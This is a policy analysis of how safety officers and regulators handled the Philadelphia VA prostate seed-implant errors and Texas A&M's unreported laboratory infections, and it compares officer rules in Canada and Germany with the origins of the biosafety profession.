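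The NRC calls a reportable error in treatment a medical event. For these implants, the two main kinds were a dose to the prostate that differed from the prescription by 20% or more, and a dose to another organ that exceeded the plan by at least 50% and at least half a sievert. The hospital must telephone the NRC by the day after it discovers a medical event and send a written report within 15 days.

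The programme's ninth case could have been a warning. On 3 February 2003, 40 of the 74 seeds meant for the patient's prostate ended up in the bladder. The surgical team recovered them, and before the procedure ended the doctor revised the written directive to show the number of seeds that had stayed in the prostate. The VA reported the case as a possible medical event. The NRC inspected the hospital and decided that the case wasn't a medical event, because the treatment matched the revised directive.

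In October 2005 it happened again, with 45 of 90 seeds. This time the National Health Physics Program made the decision, with an NRC inspector present, and followed the earlier ruling. The chairman of the NRC (2010) wrote to Senator Arlen Specter that these inspections had not produced enough evidence of wider weaknesses to justify suspending the programme. He also acknowledged that the rules were unclear about when and how doctors should enter information in the written directive.

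The doctor doesn't seem to have been hiding anything. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Brachytherapy Treatment of Prostate Cancer* (2010) found no falsified records, and a senior VA official told the reviewers that doctors were required to correct the directive in this way. But if a doctor can change the directive to match the treatment, comparing the two won't catch a bad treatment. When the hospital reviewed all its cases in 2008, both of these counted as medical events after all.

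### The year without dose checks

In November 2006, workers installing a new computer system in the radiation oncology department found too few network sockets, so they unplugged the computer that ran the planning software. CT scans could no longer reach it, and nobody could calculate what dose a patient had received. The VA Office of Inspector General found that the fault lasted until November 2007 and that the hospital kept implanting seeds during that time.

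Radiation safety staff noticed the problem quickly. In an audit on 31 January 2007, they recorded that no post-implant dose plans were being made and that this should be fixed as soon as possible. The radiation safety committee met in March. The Inspector General concluded that the committee discussed the audit, while the NRC's inspectors found no discussion of the computer problem. Neither found any sign that the committee acted. In April a staff member closed the repair request because the socket now worked, although the computer still wasn't communicating properly, and never filed another. The backlog was about three months at the June audit and six months at the August audit.

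The safety officer reported the missing plans to the committee in September and again in December, but the committee assigned nobody to deal with them. The hospital's director signed the minutes of the September meeting, yet the Inspector General found no indication that anyone had raised the problem with managers above the radiation oncology department.

At least 16 patients had implants during this period without a timely dose check. Seven patients never got the check because the scan files were lost. The American College of Radiation Oncology also missed the problem, and gave the department a full three-year accreditation in August 2007, while the computer was still disconnected.

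### How the errors came to light

An unrelated mistake brought the errors to light. The hospital's two implanting doctors preferred seeds of different strengths, and the standard prescription form had one doctor's preference printed on it. In April 2008 the other doctor planned a treatment with the stronger seeds but signed the form without changing it. A member of the radiation safety staff ordered the weaker seeds and sent the supplier both the treatment plan and the form, which disagreed. Another checked the package when it arrived, and a physicist tested one of the seeds. Nobody noticed the mistake, and the patient received the weaker seeds on 5 May.

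A week later the radiation safety staff found the mismatch during an audit. The officer told the National Health Physics Program the same day but said it was not a medical event, because the projected dose was within the permitted margin. On 15 May a physicist calculated that the actual dose was 47% of the prescribed dose.

The National Health Physics Program asked the hospital to check another 10 to 20 cases, and the hospital found more low doses. By 11 June it had found 45 patients whose dose was at least 20% too low, and its director suspended the programme. Over the following months the review expanded to cover every implant since 2002. By October the VA had reported 92 medical events, and the final count was 97. In 57 of those 92, the prostate had received too little radiation, and in the other 35 another part of the body had received too much.

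The director stopped the implants six years after the first one. The last implant was on 2 June, three weeks after the officer learned of the wrong seeds. At that point the mistake still looked isolated, and it was the only one involving seed strength.

### The fine and the argument over 97 errors

In March 2010 the NRC proposed a fine of $227,500, the second-largest it had ever issued to a medical facility, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *NRC fines Phila. VA $227,500 over prostate care* (2010). The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2010) breaks the fine down as follows.

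| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| No procedure for verifying that patients had received the prescribed dose | $104,000 |
| No alternative way to check doses while the computer link was down | $104,000 |
| No comparison of the treatment plan with the prescription, which let the wrong seeds through | $6,500 |
| No training in reporting for a doctor and the physicists | $6,500 |
| Failure to notify the NRC of medical events by the next day | $6,500 |

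The two large fines were the legal maximum, ten times the usual starting point, because the hospital had performed so badly for so long. Errors from before November 2004 were too old to fine. The NRC fined the hospital for late notification even though the hospital had not known that most of the errors it reported late were medical events. The NRC decided that the staff had enough information to work this out once each treatment was complete.

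The NRC attributed the failures to a lack of management oversight and safety culture, and criticized the officer and the committee for inadequate oversight of the programme. Yet it cited no violation of 35.24, the rule on the officer's authority and resources. Perhaps the NRC thought the hospital had given its officer enough of both, or perhaps "sufficient" is too vague a standard to base a penalty on when more specific rules are available.

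The NRC fined only the VA, not the officer. It separately sent one of the doctors a formal demand for information about his current and future involvement in NRC-regulated work.

At a conference in December 2009, the VA rejected seven of the eight apparent violations. It accepted all of them in January 2010, but two weeks later it proposed withdrawing about three-quarters of the medical events. A panel of outside experts had recommended new criteria based on where the seeds ended up rather than on the dose the prostate absorbed. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, these criteria would have reduced the number of medical events from 97 to 17. The NRC refused and said the VA could apply for an exemption or petition for a rule change if it wanted a different definition.

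The VA had a reasonable point about the measurements. The hospital used D90, the minimum dose that reaches 90% of the prostate. The Inspector General noted that the prostate is swollen on the day after surgery, which makes D90 look too low, and that two experts can draw the prostate's outline differently on the same scan. The hospital also prescribed a higher dose than usual, so some patients whose dose fell well short of the prescription may still have received enough to treat the cancer.

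The objection about swelling is weaker for the final count than for the first. The NRC inspectors recorded that patients with low readings had new scans, and that an independent doctor and physicist redid the calculations before the hospital classified these patients as underdosed. The inspectors considered the method consistent with normal practice.

The evidence on harm is mixed. A medical consultant for the NRC reviewed 24 of the cases and found the seed placement "quite erratic". The consultant thought excess radiation could have contributed to one patient's rectal bleeding. The Inspector General found that cancer recurrence and complications across all 114 patients were within the normal range, though many had been followed for only a few years. Even by the VA's own criteria, the hospital made 17 serious errors, and it dismissed its clearest warnings.

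### What the power to stop depends on

The officer in Philadelphia had the legal power to halt implants and, as far as the NRC's documents show, never used it. For most of the six years, this was because the officer didn't know anything was wrong. Two physicists suspected a problem, but neither told the radiation safety staff. One told the doctor in 2002 that patients were getting too little radiation, and the doctor did nothing. The other raised it with a doctor at the affiliated institution that supplied the contract staff.

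The ban on retaliation covers contractors and would have applied to both physicists if they had gone to the NRC. But they told inspectors that the hospital had never taught them what a medical event was or how to report one, and legal protection for reporting violations is of little use to people who don't recognize them.

An officer can also find problems without waiting for someone to report them, but that takes staff with the time and skill to look in the right place. The quarterly audits in 2007 checked the written directives and found them in full compliance, during the same months when nobody could tell whether patients were getting the doses written on them. The officer's annual audits for 2006 and 2007 were never finished, and there is no indication that the committee asked for them. The NRC did not establish whether the officer was short of staff or had neglected them.

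It was also unclear what counted as an error. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, one of the doctors admitted to a VA reviewer that he had known some doses were too low and had done nothing, because the hospital had no policy for such cases. The hospital's procedures didn't require anyone to verify the dose, so there was no threshold below which someone had to act. Federal rules set a threshold of 20%, but the two bladder cases had shown that revising the prescription could remove a large discrepancy. An officer who tried to stop the programme in 2005 would have contradicted both the VA's inspectors and an earlier NRC ruling.

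But lack of information doesn't explain the year without dose checks. The officer knew the computer was disconnected, had audits documenting the backlog, and didn't need a subtle definition of error to see that the hospital was treating patients without checking the results. The Inspector General concluded that the hospital should have halted implants until the problem was fixed. The NRC blamed complacency. Another, more sympathetic reason may be that stopping would have meant telling men with cancer that their treatment was called off, whereas carrying on did no harm that anyone could see at the time. Staff could still count the seeds on the scans, and the doctors believed the implants must be good because patients weren't having complications.

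This part of the case is the strongest evidence against relying on written stop authority. An officer can have the power, the facts and an obvious reason to act, and still put the matter on the agenda of the next committee meeting. The VA's corrective actions removed some of that discretion. Staff would have to stop a procedure if they had any uncertainty about the treatment, and implants could go ahead only when the planning computer was working. Any deviation of more than 10% from the prescribed dose would be reported directly to the officer. The NRC requires a report at 20%, so the officer would hear about a run of poor implants before they became violations. The hospital also agreed to revise its contract so that the outside doctors and physicists came under the officer's authority.

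In August 2010 the NRC fined the VA another $39,000 over prostate cancer programmes at 12 other hospitals, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NRC fines VA $39K over radiation violations in prostate cancer programs* (2010). The VA had failed to recognize problems in those programmes even after the NRC cited similar ones in Philadelphia.

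## Texas A&M's unreported infections and the responsible official

The Philadelphia hospital reported most of its errors late because its staff had not recognized them as errors. Texas A&M University, by contrast, knew about a researcher's infection in 2006 but took a year to report it to the government, although federal rules required an immediate report. The researcher had caught brucellosis from an experiment, a state laboratory had confirmed the diagnosis, and she had told the university.

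*Brucella*, the bacterium that infected her, is a select agent, so the university had a responsible official whose job was to ensure compliance.

### What the rules require

Before 1996 the US had no oversight programme for select agents, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2007). Congress first regulated transfers between laboratories. In 2002, after letters containing anthrax had killed five people, it required every institution that possesses select agents to register. The CDC and the US Department of Agriculture run the programme together.

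GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), testimony to Congress by the federal audit agency, describes the registration process. The applicant submits a floor plan, the laboratory's procedures and the aims of the work, and explains how it will keep unauthorized people out. Registration lasts three years and covers only the agents and work that the programme has approved, so an institution that wants to do riskier work has to seek approval again.

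The rules also require an FBI security risk assessment for everyone who works with a select agent, not just the responsible official. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 8,902 people had an active assessment in 2024, and the programme denied access to 18 people that year.

The programme also inspects institutions. In 2007 it aimed to visit each one every three years, though it didn't have to. In 2024 it carried out 196 inspections and had 230 institutions on its register. It can also suspend or revoke a registration. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of what the programme could teach AI regulators, reports that about ten institutions had lost their permission this way by 2016.

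The responsible official's duties are in 42 CFR 73.9, which FindLaw reproduces. The official must know the rules and have the authority to act on the institution's behalf. The official must also ensure that every room where people store or use select agents is inspected annually, with the results documented and any deficiencies corrected. If a diagnostic sample turns out to contain anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or one of several other agents, the official must tell the government immediately. The official has seven days to report the remaining agents.

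The institution must report a theft, loss or release. The responsible official must ensure that the institution complies, so a missing report is also the official's failure.

A biosafety officer's main concern is whether somebody could get hurt, whether or not the microbe is on a government list. The responsible official also has to know who has a key, how many vials are in the freezer and whether CDC has approved the experiment. Unlike most biosafety officers under the NIH Guidelines, the official deals directly with the government. But the FBI check doesn't test skill in biosafety, and section 73.9 doesn't limit the institution's power to replace the official.

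The same person can hold both posts. At Texas A&M the biosafety officer was also an alternate responsible official, who stands in when the responsible official is away.

### A year of silence

On 9 February 2006, a tuberculosis researcher helped colleagues with an experiment that turned *Brucella* into an airborne mist. She knew how to operate the aerosol chamber, but she was neither trained nor approved to work with *Brucella*. Her respirator and loose protective glasses would have been enough for tuberculosis, which people usually catch by inhaling the bacteria. *Brucella* can also enter through the eyes, and investigators concluded that it did so while she was cleaning the chamber.

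CDC inspectors arrived for a routine visit 13 days later. They recorded 47 shortcomings but did not find out about the exposure, which nobody at the university had noticed yet.

The researcher fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor diagnosed flu. When she didn't recover, a specialist found an unidentified microbe in her blood, and she remembered the *Brucella*. The state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on 16 April. CDC told GAO that if she had not made the connection, the infection might have become more severe and reached her central nervous system or the lining of her heart.

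The Sunshine Project's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever)* reports that a hospital had already telephoned a professor and the biosafety officer, on 3 April, to tell them that three laboratory workers had tested positive for Q fever. The bacterium that causes it, *Coxiella burnetii*, is also a select agent.

The university reported neither case to CDC. The biosafety officer later told GAO that he had investigated the *Brucella* infection and written a report. The copy GAO received was dated 17 June 2006 but discussed incidents from 2007, and the university did not explain the discrepancy.

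In November 2006 GAO visited the campus for a study of high-containment laboratories and met with all the key officials who knew about the incidents. GAO asked whether any laboratory worker had been exposed to a select agent, and nobody mentioned the four who had tested positive.

### How the infections came out

Edward Hammond's Sunshine Project, the watchdog group that had surveyed biosafety committees, was already asking for the university's accident records under the Texas Public Information Act. In *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, Hammond (2007) recalled that the university first replied with a single page. Months of correspondence followed, and the local district attorney, who enforces the Act, became involved. On 10 April 2007 the university released e-mails about the *Brucella* infection, as Scoop reported at the time. The university filed its report with CDC the same month.

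CDC responded quickly, ordering the laboratory on 20 April to stop all work with *Brucella* and the whole university to stop making aerosols of select agents. Its inspectors also found the Q fever test results, which the university reported on 24 April. The public learned of these results in June, when the Sunshine Project obtained more documents. On 30 June CDC extended the order to all select agent work at Texas A&M, the first time it had stopped such work across an entire institution.

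In late July a team of 18 investigators arrived. CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) summarized their 21-page report, which included these findings:

- CDC had not approved some of the experiments, including work with *Brucella*.
- People without approval had had access to select agents at least seven times.
- Three vials of a select agent were missing.
- The aerosol chamber opened directly into the laboratory.
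- The university had not properly documented how it corrected problems from earlier inspections.

More papers emerged in September describing a graduate student who had accidentally injected her hand with *Brucella* in 2004. Apparently no one reported the accident to CDC.

Two senior research officials resigned. In February 2008 the university announced that it would pay $1 million in a settlement, while denying liability. It was the largest penalty for select agent violations up to then. The Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services counted more than a dozen violations and could have sought up to $500,000 for each, so the maximum was at least $6 million.

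Texas A&M itself proposed the amount of its $1 million fine. Its new president, Elsa Murano, said she did so because she wanted the research to resume sooner, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). The research had by then been suspended for almost eight months, which probably put more pressure on the university than the prospect of a fine did.

### Why nobody reported

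Ignorance of the rules was part of the problem. The biosafety officer told GAO that he had no training in biosafety. He was an industrial hygienist who had taken on the extra post when his predecessor retired, and he did not know what an alternate responsible official was supposed to do. *Select Agents and Toxins*, the HHS Inspector General's record of the settlement, includes the allegation that the responsible official was not familiar with the regulations.

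University officials said they had thought they needed to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure. This might excuse their failure to report the Q fever exposures, because the evidence was raised antibody levels, which don't show when or where someone was exposed to the bacterium. One of the workers had recently arrived from a laboratory in China that had the bacterium, and another claimed to have been exposed many years earlier. CDC still believed that the exposures had happened at Texas A&M.

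But the brucellosis was a confirmed illness, so the university should have reported it even under its own reading of the rules. Confusion about definitions doesn't explain the November meeting very well either, because a sick colleague with a laboratory diagnosis was an obvious answer to GAO's question.

Neither GAO nor the Inspector General describes a manager stopping a responsible official who wanted to call CDC, and the official already had the authority to act for the university. The trouble was that a report would have drawn attention to the official's own work. Anyone investigating the infection would have found that the infected researcher had no approval to be near *Brucella* and that the experiment had no approval either. The responsible official was supposed to prevent both violations.

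The university had its own reasons to keep quiet. GAO mentioned bad publicity and the risk that a funder might suspend research. The chance of getting caught must also have seemed small. A GAO official told Congress that CDC's inspectors depend on documents and honest reporting, according to CIDRAP News' *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs* (2007).

Incentive probably explains the silence after April 2006 better than incompetence does, though ignorance made the silence easier to keep up. The university's chancellor, Mike McKinney, favoured the more innocent explanation. "Never assume a conspiracy if it could just be incompetence," he told the Dallas Morning News, in remarks repeated by Inside Higher Ed. There was plenty of incompetence, but it doesn't exclude a motive. Someone who is unsure whether a rule applies, and would be in trouble if it did, has little reason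 to look it up.

### What the records requests added

Hammond had no research to protect or violations of his own to hide. His requests did not depend on the university's view of what counted as an exposure. The university had to hand over what was in its files, and an official outside the university could enforce that. Once CDC knew about one infection, its inspectors found violations they had missed on their routine visit.

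But records requests have serious limits as a check on internal officers. Many private laboratories are not subject to open records laws. CDC refused Hammond's requests about the select agent programme, and would neither confirm nor deny that its report on Texas A&M existed, even though the Dallas Morning News had already put it online. Pearson (2007), another witness at the October 2007 congressional hearing, wanted Congress to narrow the law on withholding such information.

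A records request can also reveal only what somebody has written down. After the Texas A&M story broke, Hammond asked other institutions for their accident records. Two Texas universities with long-standing select agent programmes released reports they had sent to CDC since April 2007, but denied having any record of an earlier incident, even a false alarm. Hammond suspected that they were withholding records or had avoided making them. If they had avoided making them, requests like his could penalize the institutions that keep the most careful records.

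The case depended on one small, unusually persistent group, the Sunshine Project, which had filed more than 1,000 requests by its director's count. The group suspended operations in February 2008, the same month that Texas A&M announced the settlement.

### What changed, and how to read the numbers

At the hearing, CDC's Richard Besser acknowledged that inspectors needed to interview more people and read a wider range of documents. CDC was also drafting guidance on what counts as an exposure.

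The responsible official's duties have grown since 2006, when the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsible Official* had five requirements. The current version also requires the official to be physically present at the institution, not just available by telephone. In training slides, the Federal Select Agent Program gives the example of an institution where the official and the alternate were sometimes both out of town.

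Another new duty, more relevant to what happened at Texas A&M, requires the official to give people the contact details of two government hotlines where they can report safety or security concerns anonymously. A worker who knew about an unreported infection could now report it without going through the official or giving a name. The worker would still have to recognize that something is wrong, and in a small laboratory the official may easily guess who called.

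Several witnesses, including Texas A&M's interim president, wanted to go further, with a no-fault system that would not penalize people for reporting accidents. The existing system does not guarantee this. One university that disclosed its own unapproved experiments to CDC and cooperated fully still appears in the HHS OIG list of penalties.

Other laboratories started reporting more incidents. Stupak (2007), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Bart Stupak*, told the hearing that CDC had received more than 100 incident reports in four years, over a third of them in 2007. He asked why reports had risen so steeply. Hammond credited the publicity about Texas A&M.

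Reports of releases have kept growing. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) explains that the 2002 laws require the government to tell Congress each year about the thefts, losses and releases that institutions report. There were 219 reports of releases for 2019, according to documents that the campaign group Judicial Watch obtained. For 2024 there were 273. Meanwhile, the number of registered institutions fell from about 400 in 2007 to 230 in 2024.

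American laboratories probably did not become so much more dangerous. The University of Texas at Austin admitted in 2007 that over seven years it had failed to report 10 of 13 accidents that required federal notification. If it had reported all 13 instead of three, it would have looked more than four times as dangerous with the same number of accidents.

The term "release" also covers incidents in which no pathogen leaves the laboratory. In 2018, 138 of 193 reports concerned people handling an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar protective equipment. None of the releases in 2024 caused an illness or spread outside a laboratory. There were nine reported losses and no thefts that year. One institution found its missing material, and the other eight losses turned out to be record-keeping problems.

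A large number of minor reports with no illnesses suggests good reporting but doesn't prove it, because laboratory infections are rare enough that a year without one may just be luck. The figures also leave out any illness that an institution doesn't report, as they did with the brucellosis case until April 2007.

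## Safety officers written into law in Canada and Germany

Texas A&M's biosafety officer had no training in biosafety, and the NIH Guidelines did not require any. Canadian law doesn't let laboratories work with dangerous pathogens without a biosafety officer, and it sets requirements for the post that he would have struggled to meet. Germany's rules make it hard to dismiss a radiation protection officer, and when management rejects the officer's proposal for fixing a problem, it must send the regulator a copy of its reasons.

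### No officer, no licence

Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) bans people, with some exceptions, from knowingly working with pathogens in risk group 2 or above without a licence from the Minister of Health. The Public Health Agency of Canada regulates the laboratories. Unlike the NIH Guidelines, the Act applies whether or not the government funds the work, and the agency's statistics include a category for do-it-yourself biologists.

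An applicant must designate a biological safety officer before the Minister can issue the licence, which names the officer. The officer must normally live in Canada. The designation takes effect when the officer sends the Minister written consent or starts doing the job, whichever comes first. If the officer leaves, the licence holder must designate a successor and inform the Minister without delay, but doesn't have to explain why the officer left.

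The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015) require a biosafety officer to know enough microbiology for the risks of the work, the relevant laws, and the biosafety and biosecurity standards that apply. They don't require a degree, an exam or a minimum number of years in the field, which makes the Canadian requirements much looser than those for radiation safety officers in US hospitals.

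The applicant may also be the officer. This is probably unavoidable for someone running a small laboratory alone, but it means the law guarantees that the officer is named and knowledgeable, not that they are independent.

### What the Canadian officer can do

The officer checks licence applications, arranges training, carries out inspections and audits, and helps investigate accidents. Anyone working under the licence must hand over records the officer needs. Researchers must tell the officer before they arrange to import, export or transfer a pathogen. They must also give written notice if they intend to make a pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. They don't need the officer's permission to do any of these things.

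Every licence forbids the holder and staff from obstructing the officer. Anyone who breaks a licence condition breaks the Act, and the Minister can then suspend or revoke the licence. A suspension normally takes effect 31 days after the holder receives notice, but if the danger is serious and imminent, the Minister can impose it immediately by telling the holder.

The regulations do not list stopping work among the officer's powers, and their sections on the officer do not restrict the officer's dismissal. Most of the officer's findings go to the employer. If someone keeps breaking the rules after a warning, the officer must inform the licence holder in writing but has no further duty. The officer must tell the Minister directly only when a laboratory is found to have unintentionally acquired a pathogen its licence doesn't cover, or when a delivery of an especially dangerous pathogen or toxin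 is more than 24 hours late.

It is strange that the officer reports a missing parcel directly to the government, while the employer alone deals with a laboratory that ignores the officer's warnings. The Minister can order the officer personally to provide any relevant information, which lets the agency get around an uncooperative management, but only if it has some reason to ask.

### How incidents reach the Canadian government

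A technician who suspects an accidental release, a theft or an infection must tell the licence holder without delay. The licence holder must then inform the Minister without delay if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that an incident "has, or may have, caused disease". Texas A&M officials said they had thought they only had to report confirmed illnesses. That excuse would be much harder to make in Canada, where a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

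The Act also bars prosecutors from using the information in a mandatory report against the person who provided it, unless that person lied or showed reckless disregard for others' safety. This provides part of the no-fault system that witnesses asked Congress for after the Texas A&M case. The protection covers only criminal proceedings, so the Minister could still suspend the licence.

*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) analyses the agency's latest annual figures. Laboratories filed 185 incident reports in 2024, of which 71 were confirmed exposures, affecting 132 people. One person had a confirmed laboratory-acquired infection, with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, and two more infections were suspected. Six exposures involved *Brucella melitensis*, a relative of the bacteria that infected people in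 Texas.

Half of the laboratories reported within five days of the exposure. This was the shortest median delay since 2020, but it is still long for a report meant to be made "without delay".

There were 67.5 confirmed exposures per 1,000 licences, compared with an average of 55.5 over the previous eight years, but the difference was not statistically significant. Better reporting may explain part of any increase, because the agency had been using webinars and inspections to teach laboratories what to report.

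Laboratories must also send a follow-up report explaining what caused the exposure, and they can name more than one cause. They blamed human factors, such as a lapse in concentration or a skipped step, in 62% of the confirmed exposures, and problems with management and oversight in 28%. Since the institution writes the report, the 28% figure may well be too low.

Private companies had an average of 11.5 exposures per 1,000 licences between 2016 and 2023, while academic laboratories had 107. Companies may do less hazardous work, be more careful, or report fewer of their exposures. In 2024 their exposures affected an average of four people each, the most of any sector. This could be because companies reported only the accidents that were too big to overlook, but a few large accidents could produce the same average. The agency doesn't know how many people work under each licence, so it can't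 tell from its data which explanation is right.

Longer-term figures suggest that most exposures do little harm. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, studied 1,058 people exposed between 2016 and 2024 and found that 96.6% did not develop an infection, while about 36 people did.

These totals leave out some accidents. Laboratories do not have to report incidents with risk group 1 microbes or exposures to unprocessed samples such as blood, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Voluntary Incident Reporting*. The agency also cannot estimate how many mandatory reports it never receives. Without comparable national figures from other countries, nobody can tell whether Canada's officers make its laboratories safer.

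### The German radiation protection officer

Germany's Radiation Protection Act separates the person responsible for radiation protection from the officer who looks after it day to day. The responsible person is the licence holder or its representative. In a hospital owned by a local authority, this is usually the head of administration or the managing director, according to lecture slides by Universität Oldenburg (2020). In a doctor's practice, it is the owner. Whoever holds this role, called "management" below, remains legally responsible after appointing an officer.

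Section 70 of the Act requires management to appoint as many officers as radiation protection needs. The appointment must be in writing, according to the town of Gerlingen's guide *Strahlenschutzbeauftragter*, and must set out the officer's tasks and powers. The officer needs certified expertise, and management must promptly notify the authority that supervises radiation protection of the appointment. Guidance on the FIM-Portal (2024), which the federal environment ministry approved, adds that management must also notify the authority when it removes an officer or changes the officer's tasks or powers.

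In Germany, the regulator can also declare that someone does not count as an officer because they have too little power or expertise. It can therefore treat the post as vacant if an employer appoints a well-qualified person but gives them no say, a problem that a list of names cannot solve.

US hospitals must give their officers a general power to stop unsafe work, but the Act does not give every officer that power. The work an officer can halt depends largely on the written appointment, although section 72 requires both the officer and management to act without delay when people are in danger. The same section requires management to provide suitable rooms and equipment and enough suitable staff (gesetze.legal, *§ 72 StrlSchG*).

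The Act also covers outside workers in at least some settings. According to the text published by Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg (2025), a state inspectorate, firms that send staff to sites where they may receive significant doses from natural radioactivity must prove that those staff have to obey the host site's officers. The Philadelphia hospital agreed to a similar rule for its contract staff only after the errors came to light.

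### Protection against dismissal

Section 70 forbids anyone to obstruct officers in their duties or disadvantage them for doing their job. A hospital that denies an officer a promotion because of a critical audit breaks the law. But the officer has to show that the audit led to the denial, and an employer can usually find another reason for preferring someone else.

The protection against dismissal avoids much of this argument about motives. While an employee serves as the officer, the employer can dismiss them only for a cause serious enough to justify ending the employment immediately, such as theft. The protection continues for a year after the person stops being the officer.

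Under US retaliation rules, the dispute is about the employer's real reason for acting. A German officer, by contrast, can start by pointing out that the employer has no grounds for immediate dismissal, and doesn't need to prove the managing director's motive.

The Act leaves two sizeable gaps in the officer's protection. First, it protects the officer's employment more firmly than the post, so management can move the officer to another role, provided this isn't punishment for doing their duty. Management has to tell the authority about the removal, so a regulator that sees three officers in two years can ask why. Second, the protection against dismissal covers only officers employed by the responsible organization. An outside consultant who serves as the officer has to rely on the contract and the general ban on disadvantage.

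### The Philadelphia dispute under German rules

The most unusual German rule is in section 71, which deals with cooperation between the officer and management. The Philadelphia hospital's year without dose checks is a good case to try it on, because the officer knew about the problem and the hospital carried on regardless. Under German law, the dispute could have gone like this:

1. In January the officer's audit finds that nobody is calculating how much radiation patients have received. The officer must tell management without delay, as with any defect that impairs radiation protection.
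2. The officer proposes that the hospital stop implanting seeds until the planning computer works, or get another hospital to calculate the doses.
3. Management can accept the proposal, in which case the matter stays inside the hospital. If the two sides can't agree, management must reject the proposal in writing and give its reasons.
4. Management sends copies of the rejection, including the reasons, to the authority and to the staff council, which represents the employees of a public hospital. (In a private company, the works council gets the copy.)
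5. The authority now has a letter in which management acknowledges the missing dose checks and explains why it means to continue without them. The authority can ask questions, inspect the hospital or order a change.

Management has to tell the regulator, so the officer only has to make a proposal and stick to it, without denouncing anyone. The rule also changes how management decides. A managing director may be willing to tell an officer in person that the repair can wait, but less willing to sign a letter saying so and send it to the regulator. Some disputes probably end because giving way is easier than writing the letter.

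In the real case, though, the radiation safety committee failed to act but never rejected anything. Section 71 sets no deadline for management's answer, so a German hospital could also keep postponing a decision on a proposal. An officer would have to ask for something specific, preferably in writing, and then treat silence as a refusal. The German rule helps only officers who make a proposal, and the Philadelphia officer reported the problem but doesn't seem to have demanded a halt.

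The rule also relies on management to report itself. Management breaks the law if it never sends the letter, but the authority may not find out unless the officer or the staff council tells it.

Canadian officers must already write to the licence holder about violations that people refuse to correct. If the regulations also required a copy to go to the Public Health Agency, an ignored warning would reach the regulator in much the same way as a rejected proposal does in Germany.

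### The case against these protections

One objection is the cost. Germany's environment ministry recently reviewed the Radiation Protection Act for paperwork to cut. Its draft law, the *Gesetz zum Bürokratierückbau, zur Digitalisierung und zur weiteren Modernisierung des Strahlenschutzrechts*, would save businesses about €19.8 million a year. Management could send the rejection letter and the notice of an officer's appointment electronically, but the draft would still require both and would not change the protection against dismissal.

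The ministry had a good opportunity to abolish the letter and didn't, which suggests that the rule imposes little burden. But the burden may be small because managers hardly ever write such letters. They may usually follow their officers' advice, or officers may have learned not to press the point.

Rigidity is a more serious concern for small organizations. A dentist with one X-ray machine can't employ several officers and a lawyer to draft their appointments, as a nuclear plant can. German law allows for this by requiring officers only where radiation protection needs them, so a dentist with the right expertise can do without one. In *Organisatorische Voraussetzungen für einen erfolgreichen betrieblichen Strahlenschutz* (2020), Germany's radiation protection commission (SSK) likewise asked when a formal management system makes sense, and set out to consider the different situations of nuclear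 technology, industry, research and medicine. These concessions are reasonable, but the smaller the organization, the more likely it is that the person doing the work is the only one checking it.

The protection against dismissal can also protect a bad officer. Being slow, timid or wrong about the physics does not usually justify immediate dismissal. The hospital can give the post to someone better, but must then generally wait a year before dismissing the former officer with notice. This burden is real but limited, and much better than having to keep an incompetent officer in charge of safety. It is also smaller in Germany than it would be in the United States, because German law already requires a valid reason to dismiss most employees after six months in the job.

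A timid officer is harder to deal with. Management has little reason to replace someone who never objects, and the authority receives no letters alerting it to the problem. Job security makes it safer for officers to speak up but doesn't ensure that they will.

There don't seem to be any published figures on how many rejection letters German authorities receive, what they do with them, or how often officers have used the dismissal rule in court. A low number would be hard to interpret, because a rule that deters managers from overruling or dismissing their officers would leave few cases to count. The authorities could learn more by comparing the letters they receive with the defects their own inspectors find. If inspectors kept finding serious defects at hospitals that had never sent a letter, the officers there were probably missing problems, keeping quiet about them or letting their proposals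 go unanswered.

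## ABSA credentials for biosafety professionals

US federal rules set the training that hospital radiation safety officers must have, and Canadian law requires biosafety officers to know some microbiology. The NIH Guidelines set no qualifications for biosafety officers, so the profession wrote its own. ABSA International offers two voluntary credentials for a fee, but in March 2026 it asked NIH not to make them compulsory.

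### From weapons laboratories to a profession

The profession grew out of the US Army's biological weapons programme. In *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, Barbeito and Kruse describe a meeting at Camp Detrick, Maryland, on 18 April 1955, where 14 people from the Army's three main weapons laboratories compared safety problems. Everyone there needed a secret clearance. The conferences that followed included unclassified sessions from 1957 so that outsiders could attend. Universities, hospitals and companies were taking part by 1966, according to a later part of the history by Kruse and Barbeito.

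At the conferences, safety staff could report experiments on their own accidents. At Detrick, someone had dropped a glass Petri dish and five people had been infected with tularemia, a bacterial disease, though only two fell ill. Safety staff re-enacted the accident by dropping 20 glass dishes of a test bacterium, and their air samplers picked it up in a hallway 70 feet away. Plastic dishes released fewer bacteria when they fell, so Detrick switched to plastic. Spraying disinfectant on the broken glass threw more bacteria into the air, so staff began to flood spills and cover them with soaked towels.

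The group became a formal association only at its 1984 conference, which also included a presentation on the newly published system of four biosafety levels. According to Kruse and Barbeito, the founders did not follow their own constitution in the first election and had to hold another. The association had more than 800 members when Kruse and Barbeito wrote their history in the late 1990s. By September 2025 it represented more than 1,900 experts, according to ABSA International's *Statement on NIH's Announcement of the Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2025).

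ABSA International also publishes a quarterly journal, *Applied Biosafety*, and an ethics statement. Under the statement, members should work only in areas where they are competent and avoid conflicts of interest, but it sets no penalty for violations. The association can, however, revoke membership under its separate rules on harassment and bullying.

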